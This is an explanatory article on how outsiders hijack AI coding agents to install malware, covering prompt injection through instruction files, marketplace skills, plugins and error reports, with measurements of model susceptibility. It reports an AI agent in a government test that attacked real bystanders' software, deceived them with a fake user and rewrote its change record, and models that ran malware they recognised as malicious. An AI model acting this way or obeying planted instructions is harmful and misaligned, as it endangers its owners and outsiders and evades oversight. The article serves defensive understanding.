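# Compromised AI agents as a means of installing malware and automating cyberattacks

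## What does it mean for an AI agent to be compromised?

An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text by predicting what comes next) running in a loop with tools for actions such as running commands, editing files and browsing the web. A compromised, or hijacked, agent carries out an outsider's instructions with its owner's privileges. If the agent can run commands on a computer, those instructions can include downloading and starting malware, which is software made to act against the interests of the computer's owner. Attackers can also run their own agents and direct them at other people's systems. People often confuse the two situations because both end with an agent doing harm on somebody's machine, but the victim can do quite different things about each.

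### The agent loop and what it can reach

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The software around the model sends it the request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with text that specifies a tool and how to use it, in this case a command that runs the tests. The software runs the command and adds the output to the model's input for the next turn. The model then produces another call, perhaps to open the file where the error arose, and the cycle repeats until it produces a final answer instead of a call. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual actions as shell commands, reading and writing files, web requests, and calls to outside services.

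The model only writes text, and ordinary software turns that text into action. Whatever a tool returns, such as a web page, a bug report or an error message, joins the same stream of text as the owner's request. This allows prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instruction.

The damage a compromised agent can do depends on its system privileges, meaning what the operating system and the connected accounts allow it to do. A program's rights on an operating system depend mostly on the account that started it, so a coding agent that a programmer starts from their own account can usually do whatever the programmer can. It can read the home directory, including the key files used to log in to the company's servers. It can also use stored tokens, which are strings that stand in for passwords at online services, and connect to the internet and often to the company's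 internal network.

People allow this partly out of carelessness, but also because an agent that cannot install a package, reach the test database or upload finished code leaves those jobs to the programmer, who wanted to hand them off. However, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, endorses the security advice to keep home directories, login keys and cloud credentials entirely out of an agent's reach.

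### An ordinary intrusion, stage by stage

The usual way of describing how attackers deliver malware is much older than AI agents. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, borrowed the military term "kill chain" for the sequence of steps that an intruder has to complete. Packt's *What is an Intrusion Kill Chain?* lists the seven steps as reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The model appeals to defenders because they can stop an intrusion by breaking any one step.

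The 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target is an example of this chain without any AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) is the fullest public account. The committee's staff compiled it from press reports and outside analyses before Target had finished its own investigation, so some of the links it describes are conjecture.

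*Reconnaissance* is the choice and study of a victim. Simple web searches turned up Target's supplier pages, and files there contained enough hidden data to help map the company's internal network. The attackers chose Fazio Mechanical Services, a Pennsylvania refrigeration contractor with remote access to Target's network for billing and project management. *Weaponization* is the preparation of the malware, here probably inside a PDF or an Office document, and *delivery* was an email to Fazio at least two months before the theft. *Exploitation* is when the malware takes effect. The program seems to have recorded Fazio's passwords, and the attackers used them to enter Target's network on 12 November.

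The next stage was *installation*. Between 15 and 28 November the attackers put a card-stealing program on a small number of tills, and by 30 November it was on most of them. How they got from a supplier's billing portal to the tills is not publicly known, though they may have used a default account in some management software. Security people call this movement from the first system to others lateral movement, and it is not a separate stage among the seven. *Command and control* is the channel through which intruders send new orders to the software they have installed. The Target attackers evidently had some way back in, because they updated their data-smuggling program twice around midnight on 2 December. *Actions on objectives* was, in this case, the theft. Over two weeks the attackers sent about 11 gigabytes out of the network, between ten in the morning and six in the evening, when ordinary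 traffic would hide it. They took about 40 million card numbers, and the names and contact details of up to 70 million people.

Target's detection software raised an urgent alert each time the attackers installed the smuggling program, but the security team did not react. The company learned of the breach from the Department of Justice on 12 December. The attack may not have needed rare talent. The till malware was a tailored version of a product that sold on criminal forums for around $2,000. A director at the security firm McAfee called it "absolutely unsophisticated", while a Homeland Security official called it "incredibly sophisticated". Their disagreement suggests that it is hard to judge an attacker's skill from the result.

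### The confused deputy

The thieves who breached Target got in by stealing a supplier's password. An attacker who hijacks an agent that already has the password doesn't need to steal it, because the agent will use it on the attacker's behalf. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, a term much older than language models.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so it could store usage statistics there, and the same directory held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging notes. The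 compiler overwrote the billing records because it had permission to write to that file, even though the customer didn't.

The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer who invoked it and the operators who had licensed it to write in the directory, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given request. It was a deputy, acting for others with powers of its own, and someone who lacked those powers could use them by making a request that looked routine. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it. The customer would hand over a capability for the debugging file, and since the customer held none for the billing file, the trick would fail.

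A hijacked agent fits Hardy's pattern closely. It has its owner's files, credentials and network access, and an attacker who has none of these can use them by putting text where the agent will read it. Two differences make matters worse. Hardy's culprit was the person running the compiler, whereas an agent's attacker may be a stranger who left a comment on a public page, and the person running the agent is the victim. Hardy's remedy also requires the program to keep its two principals' requests apart. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a note for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that a language model cannot do this reliably because it has no separate categories of instruction and data, only text to continue. He calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks designers can reduce the risk but not remove it.

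His note also equates the potential harm from a hijacked agent with the worst that could happen if its owner gave the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. For an agent that can only summarise emails, that may be embarrassing. If a coding agent has a shell (a program that runs typed commands) and its user's credentials, the attacker can do what a stranger at the user's keyboard could do, including installing anything the user can install.

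### Hijacking, misuse, and attacks nobody ordered

In a hijacking, an attacker makes the victim's own agent act against the victim. Kashyap and colleagues cite public incidents in which attackers wrote malicious instructions into issues, the public bug reports on the code-hosting site GitHub. Coding agents read the issues during routine work, then copied data out of their owners' private repositories. The attacker only had to post text that the agent would later read, and needed no access to the model, the owner's request or the owner's computer.

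In operator misuse, the attacker runs the agent and it does what they ask, so the agent itself is not compromised. If the Target thieves had had an agent, they might have used it to search for suppliers with weak security, write the email to Fazio, and look for a way from the billing portal to the tills. Target would have had no control over the agent's settings or permissions, and would have had to rely on its ordinary defences and any safeguards the model's developer had built in. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) divides the research literature in a similar way, into threats to agents and the use of agents in attack and defence. A single attack can involve both, if an attacker's agent hijacks a victim's.

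An agent can also attack outsiders when nobody has hijacked it or told it to attack them. The clearest example comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it was measuring how well seven models could get through a simulated company network to a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published that August, describes how one agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 searched online for anything connected with the exercise and found two developers who had nothing to do with it. The agent then tried to slip malicious code into software that one of them maintained, an effort that lasted 34 hours according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). It planned for an automatic update to carry the code onto a machine inside the simulated network, but it was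 wrong about every step. It hid the code in a genuine bug fix and invented a user to vouch for it. When a bystander raised the alarm, the agent rewrote the record of its changes, but the maintainer rejected the code.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no resulting harm. The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately left the internet open, switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but the agent took unsanctioned actions in some runs with correct instructions too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. That is too many to dismiss as a one-off,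 but it is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

Mythos 5 had poor grounds for describing the developers as part of the simulation in its written reasoning, according to AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI from the presence of a file of guidance for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers keep. The researchers then replayed the episode in a sealed simulation, adding to the agent's notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even though it usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. When the notes included an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Most of the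 other models they tested showed a similar but smaller gap between their answers and their conduct.

*More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls this "genie behavior", and it has happened elsewhere. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four tests in which Claude models got into real companies' systems after an evaluation partner connected the models to the internet by mistake and told them they were offline. No outsider's text steered the agents in any of these episodes, so a perfect defence against hijacking would not have prevented them. The Mythos 5 agent did, however, try to hijack other people's coding assistants by leaving hidden instructions for them to find.

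### Degrees of automation

Xu and colleagues write of agents that could build "fully automated attack chains", but almost any attack involves some automation. The malware on Target's tills copied card numbers without supervision. In 2016, machines in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, were already finding and exploiting software flaws without human help. The important distinction here is who decides the next step in a situation that no programmer planned for.

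With the least automation, a human chooses every step and the agent carries it out, such as writing an email, scanning a server or explaining an error. With more automation, the agent chooses the steps and a human approves some of them, typically the risky or irreversible ones, such as using a stolen password or copying data out. With the most automation, a human names only the target or only the goal, and the agent does the rest. AISI designed its exercise this way, giving agents an objective inside a simulated network and leaving them to work through many steps alone. Mythos 5 went further, because no human had named the developers it attacked. A fully automated attack chain is an intrusion whose stages follow one another with no human decision in between. An attack can meet that standard for only a few of its stages, so a claim of full automation means little unless we know which stages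 it covers.

A hijacked agent involves two humans, its owner and the attacker. The owner may have to approve each command, but a deceived owner's approval is the owner's decision, not the attacker's. The attacker may have made their last decision when they planted the text. Attackers can also sometimes bypass the owner's approval. Kashyap and colleagues describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, through which planted instructions led the agent to change its own settings so that it no longer asked for confirmation. The agent then ran the attacker's command with no human in the loop.

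## How does an outsider take control of someone else's agent?

An outsider takes over an agent by putting text or code where the agent will find it and act on it. Most known methods rely on prompt injection, which exploits how language models process text.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

*SoK*, a survey of injection attacks (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), divides the text a model receives into three parts, ⟨s, u, d⟩. The system prompt, s, contains the developer's standing instructions, u is the user's message, and d is data such as web pages, files and tool output. The developer wants the model to follow s and u and to treat d only as material to work on, but any token (a word or a fragment of one) in the text can affect what the model writes next. In an injection, the attacker adds text to u or d, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction with authority.

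Developers label the parts of a model's input and train the model to rank them. In the ranking that Damianakis and Psounis compiled from several vendors' documents, the system prompt comes above the user's message, and tool outputs, web pages and uploaded files have no authority. However, training only makes a model tend to follow this ranking, and nothing in the model enforces it. A filter can't list every attack in advance either. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^250 texts of 50 tokens, and although nearly all of them are gibberish, an attacker can still word the same request in countless ways.

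Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, according to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026). Programs use SQL to query databases. A carelessly written program builds a query by pasting whatever a visitor types into a web form between fixed pieces of SQL. If the visitor types SQL instead of a name, the database can run that input as an instruction. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre gives a matching example of prompt injection, in which a job candidate hides a line in their CV instructing a recruiter's CV-scoring tool to approve it.

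The analogy with SQL injection misleads people about how to stop prompt injection. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's words separate from the command so that the database engine never treats them as part of it. This works because database engines already distinguish commands from data. David C says the usual countermeasures to prompt injection, such as training models to favour real instructions or marking which text is data, try to add that distinction to a technology that lacks it. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. He warns that prompt injection could cause a similar wave of breaches.

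Brodt and colleagues object instead that the analogy makes the attack sound small. They trace prompt injection, SQL injection, script injection (in which the attacker's code runs inside an application) and command injection (in which it runs in the operating system's shell) to the same root cause, a failure to separate code from data. On that point they are closer to Willison than to David C. But they stress that the results differ. SQL injection works the same way every time and usually harms only the database, while prompt injection works some of the time and can reach whatever the application has permission to use. This contrast is a little too neat, since David C notes that SQL injection can also let an attacker run code as the database server, but it holds well enough for a coding agent with its owner's permissions.

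Damianakis and Psounis report that most of the field now agrees with David C that prompt injection can be contained but not solved, and that OpenAI has said so publicly.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct injection, the attacker is the application's user and types the instruction, perhaps to make a shop's chatbot ignore the shop's rules. In indirect injection, the attacker plants the instruction in something the agent will read while working for someone else, so the user is the victim. Outsiders who hijack an agent usually use indirect injection. It scales easily, as Brodt and colleagues point out, because one poisoned page can compromise every user whose application retrieves it. Attackers can hide the text from human readers by matching its colour to the background, or put it in an image or a sound recording if the model accepts those.

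Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found injected text at more than 12,000 of them, or about one in 100,000. They also cite Google's finding that malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. An agent browsing at random would seldom meet injected text, but attackers don't have to rely on chance if they know where a victim's agent is likely to look.

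An injection overrides the instructions of the person using the model or the company that built the application. People often call this "jailbreaking" too, but a jailbreak attacks the model's safety training to get something the developer trained the model to refuse. By Damianakis and Psounis's definitions, someone who gets forbidden advice from a bare model by having it play a grandmother has jailbroken it but injected nothing, because there was no instruction to override. Making a support bot recommend a competitor is an injection, even though no safety training forbids the recommendation.

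Brodt and colleagues treat prompt injection and jailbreaking as successive steps of one attack. The injection gets the attacker's text into the model's input, and the jailbreak then overcomes any refusal. They add that the attacker can skip the jailbreak if the model would ordinarily carry out the request. This puts coding agents at risk, because programmers routinely ask them to install packages and run scripts, and a request to install a malicious package can look just like a request to install a useful one.

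### Instruction files

Many coding agents look for a text file of instructions, often called AGENTS.md, when they open a folder. Programmers use it to explain how to run a project's tests or which conventions to follow, and the agent obeys it because the file is meant to instruct agents. An outsider who can write that file can therefore give the agent instructions as if they came from the owner.

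In *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported a real attempt to take control of a customer's coding agent. The company said its software stopped the agent from installing a package that researchers had already exposed as malicious. The package was from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Forever Security's team traced the instruction to install it to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, which was disguised as ordinary engineering notes and aimed at OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The agent had accepted the instruction, but none of the attacker's code had run.

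Nobody knew how the file had reached the folder, but Forever Security's theory is that a website put it there. A web page can save a file to Downloads without a click, and can choose the file's name and contents. Operating systems won't run a downloaded program until the user approves it, but this check doesn't cover plain text files. To test the theory, the researchers built a page that saves such a file as the visitor leaves. They then gave the attacker's original file to Codex inside an isolated virtual machine, and the agent fetched and ran the malicious package. They also reproduced the attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to the researchers, the planted file gets the agent to rewrite its own configuration, after which the agent can install malware or hand over its login token.

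The test shows that a website could have planted the file, but not that one did. The file could equally have come from an archive someone unpacked, or from other malware. Yet the report's subtitle describes attackers dropping these files "From the Web", and its executive summary says that Forever Security caught this on a real machine. The company also says that the victim need not make any mistake, but someone does have to start an agent in the Downloads folder. It is unclear how common that is, because the company defines its figure of about half in two ways: as the share of its customers who run an agent in that folder, and as the share of companies whose employees run coding agents at all.

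OpenAI and Anthropic could, for example, have their agents ask the owner before following any instruction file in a folder that websites can write to. The company therefore goes too far when it argues that they have nothing to patch because an agent that obeys the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed. But no vendor can have its agent ignore such files altogether without removing a feature that programmers rely on.

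### Skills

A skill is an add-on package of written instructions, often with some code, that extends what an agent can do. The best-documented attacks through skills hit OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. Its users download skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there (The Hacker News, 2026).

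The security firm Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 malicious. It traced 335 to what looked like a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as cryptocurrency wallets, YouTube summarisers and automatic updaters, and 29 had names that a user might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's own software. Their professional-looking documentation listed a "prerequisite" that the user had to install first, which was malware for stealing passwords and other secrets. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month.

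In Koi's account, the attackers usually deceived the user, who followed the setup instructions by hand. Trend Micro, another security firm, examined 39 closely related skills and found that the agent could also follow the instructions itself. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as its model, OpenClaw either installed the false program silently or kept prompting the user to install it. With the more advanced Claude Opus 4.5, it detected the trick and stopped. Even when the agent installed the malware, the attackers still tried to deceive the user with a fake box asking for their password.

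Some of the skills did not use a fake prerequisite. Koi found two with a backdoor hidden in otherwise working code, and a supposed weather tool that sent the agent's stored credentials to an outsider. In these cases the owner has installed bad software, rather than the agent misreading an instruction, and the agent's extensive access makes the problem worse. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a test collection for tools that detect malicious skills, includes 703 real examples from ClawHub, 607 of which use a fake prerequisite. The paper accurately describes most of them as conventional malware in a new wrapper.

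Some malicious skills instead used attacks that only make sense with agents. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found one that posed as a financial adviser. It had the agent recommend products through links that earned the skill's publisher a commission, and the publisher could change the products at any time after installation. Another had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet, so that he could buy a new token cheaply before its public launch. Neither skill needed to put a conventional malicious program on the owner's machine, because the agent itself carried out the harmful instructions. Unit 42 explains that an agent follows a skill's instructions with all of its own authority, so whoever writes a skill that an owner installs can act through the owner's logged-in accounts.

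Published estimates of how many skills were malicious differ by a factor of a hundred. *SkillGate* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious skills, repeats a figure of 1,184 packages, "roughly 20% of listed skills". The count comes from the security firm Antiy, which by 5 February had tied those skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). The 20% share would be right if ClawHub had about 5,900 skills. It may have been that size at some point in February, but Koi's counts from before and after give shares of 12% and 8%. Unit 42 also cites an estimate by the firm Bitdefender that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first weeks were malicious.

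Later researchers searched much larger collections. The table compares Koi's counts with those in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), *MalSkills* (2026) and *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026).

| Count | Skills examined | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit of ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Koi, ClawHub by 16 February | over 10,700 | 824 | 8% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.2% |
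| *MalSkills*, seven marketplaces | 150,108 | 400 | 0.3% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits*, ClawHub on 20 April | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |

The researchers detected and counted malicious skills in different ways. For example, *Technical Report* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, counts a copy re-uploaded under a new name as a separate skill, and attackers re-uploaded often. Still, it is fairly clear that for a few weeks around one in ten skills on ClawHub was malicious, mostly because a handful of accounts flooded a small marketplace. The share fell to about one in a hundred as honest uploads grew and moderators removed the worst publishers. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 skills in the April count were still identifiable on ClawHub. These figures don't measure a user's chance of infection, which depends on which skills people installed, and the attackers had inflated their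 download counts and ratings to appear above honest alternatives.

In response, ClawHub's creator added a button for reporting skills, and the marketplace then began to scan uploads automatically. Unit 42 still found five harmful skills that the scanners had not blocked between February and May, including two that used the fake-prerequisite trick Koi had exposed months before.

### Plugins and the Plugin4Shell flaw

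Marketplaces for coding agents had tried to solve a related problem, in which a publisher wins trust with an honest plugin and later swaps in malicious code. Under their solution, called pinning, the marketplace reviews one version of the plugin and records a fingerprint of that version, and the agent is supposed to install no other.

In September 2026 three researchers at the security company AIR showed that this protection did not work. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that the agents asked for the version with the right fingerprint but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository (the online folder that holds its code) could make the request return different code, and the agent would install it and report no problem. The flaw affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, reported on 21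 September that Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed it, that Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and that Google would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

AIR calls this a "zero-click" attack because the victim does nothing at the moment it happens. But the victim must already have the plugin, and the attacker must control its repository, either as the original author or by taking it over. AIR says an earlier investigation found 925 skills hijacked from their maintainers in this way, affecting 134,000 agents. AIR also sells a marketplace that it says the flaw did not affect, so it has a commercial interest in raising alarm about the flaw.

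Plugin4Shell relied on a mistake in the ordinary software around the model, so it worked without the model obeying a planted sentence. Constantin reports that one extra line of code, comparing what arrived with what the agent had requested, is enough to fix the mistake. Because a patch removes the flaw, Plugin4Shell resembles SQL injection more than prompt injection, where an agent that stops obeying one malicious AGENTS.md may well obey the next.

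### Content met during ordinary work

An attacker can also put the instruction in material that an agent handles as part of its job, instead of in an add-on or guidance file. The planted GitHub issues that Kashyap and colleagues describe worked this way. In June 2026 the company Tenet Security demonstrated "agentjacking", its name for a version that uses error reports.

The attack goes through Sentry, a popular service that collects crash reports from a company's software so that programmers can fix the faults. Websites must be able to send reports from any visitor's browser, so the credential for sending them is public by design, and an outsider can use it to submit a false report. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how Tenet's researchers wrote reports containing a command, made to look like Sentry's own advice on repairing a fault. When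 a programmer asked a coding agent to deal with the outstanding errors, the agent fetched the false report along with the real ones and ran the command with the programmer's full privileges.

Tenet tried this against more than 100 real targets and reports success in 85% of cases, across the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. It also found 2,388 organisations that anyone could send false reports to. The attack also requires the organisation to have connected an agent to Sentry, so the number of vulnerable organisations is probably lower. According to Muncaster, agents ran the command even when their instructions included a warning to ignore untrusted data. That finding is more worrying than the success rate, because such a warning is the easiest defence to add and the one that most users would try.

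The agent had less reason to trust the Sentry error report than a planted AGENTS.md. The report is tool output, which has no authority in the vendors' own ranking, so an agent that obeys it is breaking its developer's rules, while an agent that obeys a planted AGENTS.md is following them. Better training could in principle reduce the Sentry problem a good deal, but it would do less about instruction files, because the agent has to judge who wrote the file as well as what kind of text it is.

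0DIN, the AI security programme of the browser maker Mozilla, demonstrated an attack using a code repository that contained no malicious code. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes how the repository exposed Claude Code to prompt injection and to a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can run commands on the victim's machine, and put the user's credentials at risk. Programmers often open strangers' repositories, and many would regard such a repository as safe.

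### What the routes have in common

Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, identifies three conditions that recur in these cases: the agent inherits its user's privileges, it loads untrusted content, and it can act with little or no human review. The inherited privileges make the attacks simple. An intruder who gets into an ordinary computer often has to find a second flaw to gain wider access, but AIR points out that a malicious plugin doesn't need one.

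Lack of review only partly explains these attacks. Many ClawHavoc victims reviewed the setup instructions and carried them out themselves, but had no good way of knowing that the documentation was false. A person asked to approve an agent's next command is often in the same position.

In each case, the untrusted content arrived through a place the owner already trusted: their own folders, a marketplace with ratings, a reviewed plugin, or their company's error tracker. An outsider could also write to each of these places, or may have been able to. ClawHub's acceptance of week-old accounts and Sentry's public credential were deliberate choices that made the services easy to use. These choices did little harm when the readers were people, who would seldom run a command because it appeared in a crash report, but an agent with shell access may run it.

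## Will a hijacked agent install malware?

A model that mistakes an outsider's text for an instruction may still refuse it, because developers train models to refuse requests that look malicious. In 2025, researchers in Italy tested whether that training would stop agents from installing malware. All 18 models they tested ran it in at least one of three situations. Newer models resist far more of these attacks, but the attacks' measured success rates vary widely with the test, the kind of agent and the number of tries the attacker gets.

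### The experiment

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues built their own agents for *The Dark Side of LLMs* (July 2025, later revised) and gave them access to a terminal, where an agent can run any command available to an ordinary user. The agents ran on a virtual machine with a standard Linux installation, and a second virtual machine served as the attacker's machine. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with open models such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek.

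The attacker worked in a black-box setting, able to supply text but with no access to the model's internals and no knowledge of how the agent searched its documents. The text contained an encoded program and instructions to decode and run it. Once running, the program would connect to the attacker's machine and accept commands from it. The researchers counted a success only when that connection arrived, so an attempt failed if the model tried to comply but got the command wrong.

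The first setting, direct injection, was meant as a baseline. The researchers typed the request to the agent themselves, and 17 of the 18 models ran the malware. An attacker who did this on their own computer would infect only that computer, so outside the laboratory direct injection matters mostly when a company runs an agent on its own servers and lets strangers talk to it.

The second setting is closer to the hijackings described so far. Many agents look up passages in a store of documents before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The researchers hid the malicious text in one of those documents, where a human reader would not notice it. They then posed as an innocent user and asked an ordinary question, for example about a company's financial report. Fifteen of the 18 models ran the malware. They usually also answered the question correctly, so the user had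 no reason to suspect anything. The paper calls this cover perfect, but its detailed results include a few runs in which the malware started and the answer was wrong.

The third setting had two agents. The first answered questions from the documents and had no terminal, while the second had a terminal and carried out whatever the first asked. The poisoned document led the first agent to pass the attacker's command to the second. All 18 models ran the command when acting as the second agent, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, the three that had resisted the poisoned document.

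### Why a model that refused a user obeyed another agent

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents. They think a model applies different standards depending on who is asking, probably because safety training concentrates on requests from humans. They built the agents identically in all three settings, and argue that trust between agents is therefore the only explanation for the difference.

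That is a slight overstatement, because two other things also changed. The command reached the second agent without the pushy wording that had surrounded it in the other tests, and that wording may be what the more careful models reacted to. The second agent's standing instructions also told it that other agents would call on it to complete operations, so it was supposed to run their commands. The distinction may not matter much to a company that uses such a system, since it would probably write similar instructions. The second agent is a confused deputy once removed, because the request comes from another agent that is entitled to make it, and nothing in the request shows that an outsider wrote it.

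A follow-up test suggests that the second agent was doing what seemed to fit the request and the tool, rather than simply obeying, and that this protected the owner only when the tool was narrow enough. The researchers took three of the models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and replaced the terminal with a tool that only checks whether another computer responds. The tool passed its input to the operating system unchecked, so an agent could use it to run other commands. All three models did so when the request came from the user or from a document. None did when it came from another agent, because the second agent passed on only the address that the tool needed. The researchers then tried a tool built around a program that can itself start other programs, and the attack worked on all three models again, even when the request came from another agent.

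### Recognising malware and running it anyway

Five of the 17 models that gave in to direct injection had identified the request as malicious while reasoning about the task. They were Magistral Medium, Llama 3.3, two sizes of Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Lupinacci and colleagues report that the models ran the program anyway because they had a tool that could do it and the request stressed urgency, a pattern the paper describes as "capability implies permission".

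This affects how much improving the models' judgement would help. When Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Llama models resisted, they did so because they recognised the request as malicious. Recognition therefore seems necessary, but it isn't enough. A year later, the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5 showed the same gap between recognition and refusal in a far more capable model.

However, the five models flagged the danger with only one of the researchers' two covering messages. With the other, they ran the program in nearly every case without any sign of having noticed it.

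### Why the choice of malware hardly matters

Lupinacci and colleagues used the same malware throughout, but there is little reason to think that agents would have installed another program less often. The model received the malware as a long string of encoded characters, which reveals almost nothing about what the program does unless the agent decodes and studies it. The model could judge only the request around the string, which would be the same for a password stealer, ransomware (which locks the owner's files until they pay) or a harmless test file. An attacker who finds wording that works can therefore reuse it with different malware. The attacker doesn't have to put the program in the text either, since the instruction file that Forever Security found told the agent to install a package from a public library.

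Once the program in the experiment connected, the attacker could use it to send over anything else, within the limits of the user's account.

The choice of malware may matter again once the agent has started it. The victim's machine in the experiment was an unmodified default installation, whereas a company laptop usually has security software that recognises common malware, and a company network may block the connection back to the attacker. The experiment measured whether the agent would start the malware on an undefended machine, not how often an infection would survive these defences.

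### What the counting rule hides

The figures of 17, 15 and 18 out of 18 models depend on a broad definition of "vulnerable". The researchers wrote six versions of the malicious text, ran each up to three times per model, and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. The figures therefore don't distinguish a model that was compromised once from one that was compromised every time.

The detailed results are more informative. The table shows how many of the six versions led each of six models to run the malware.

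| Model | Typed by the user | Hidden in a document | Sent by another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| All 18 models, share of versions | about 74% | about 58% | about 81% |

Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o-mini both count as vulnerable in all three settings, but a hidden document hijacked one of them with only one of the six versions of the text and the other with all six. The table also shows that sending the attack through a peer agent helped a great deal against models that were otherwise hard to fool, but made little difference against the rest. A few of the rest, such as DeepSeek-R1, ran the malware for fewer versions of the text when it came from a peer.

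The agents were not commercial products either. They ran commands without asking anyone for approval, and their standing instructions included only a line about working "efficiently and securely". The researchers had also arranged the poisoned passage so that the agent was likely to retrieve it. They chose this setup to test whether a model's own training is enough protection. The result is convincing for the models of mid-2025, but it is weaker evidence about a product that asks its owner before each command, and no evidence about models released since.

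The paper also raises a case in which better models would not help. A criminal could publish a free agent that runs on one of the easily tricked models and has standing instructions that play down security. Anyone who installed it would be relying on a model the attacker had picked.

### Measurements from 2026

The largest independent test is a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan with the British and American governments' AI institutes and several developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models working as coding agents, as agents with other tools, or as computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded.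 No model was immune (Dziemian, 2026), and success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had been among the most resistant models in the Italian experiment, where no hidden document got it to run the malware. Testing a model on six versions of one request is evidently a poor way to predict how it will do against hundreds of inventive people. In the competition, a model's family and training also predicted its resistance better than its general ability did, so buyers can't assume that the most capable model is the safest.

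Other independent figures are higher. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, tested 19 models, including some old and small ones such as Claude 3 Haiku. Across all of them, a language model acting as judge rated the agent as compromised in 19.6% of runs on average, while a set of fixed checks put the figure at 15.4%. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation by Maloyan and colleagues in which attacks on Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor succeeded 50–80% of the time.

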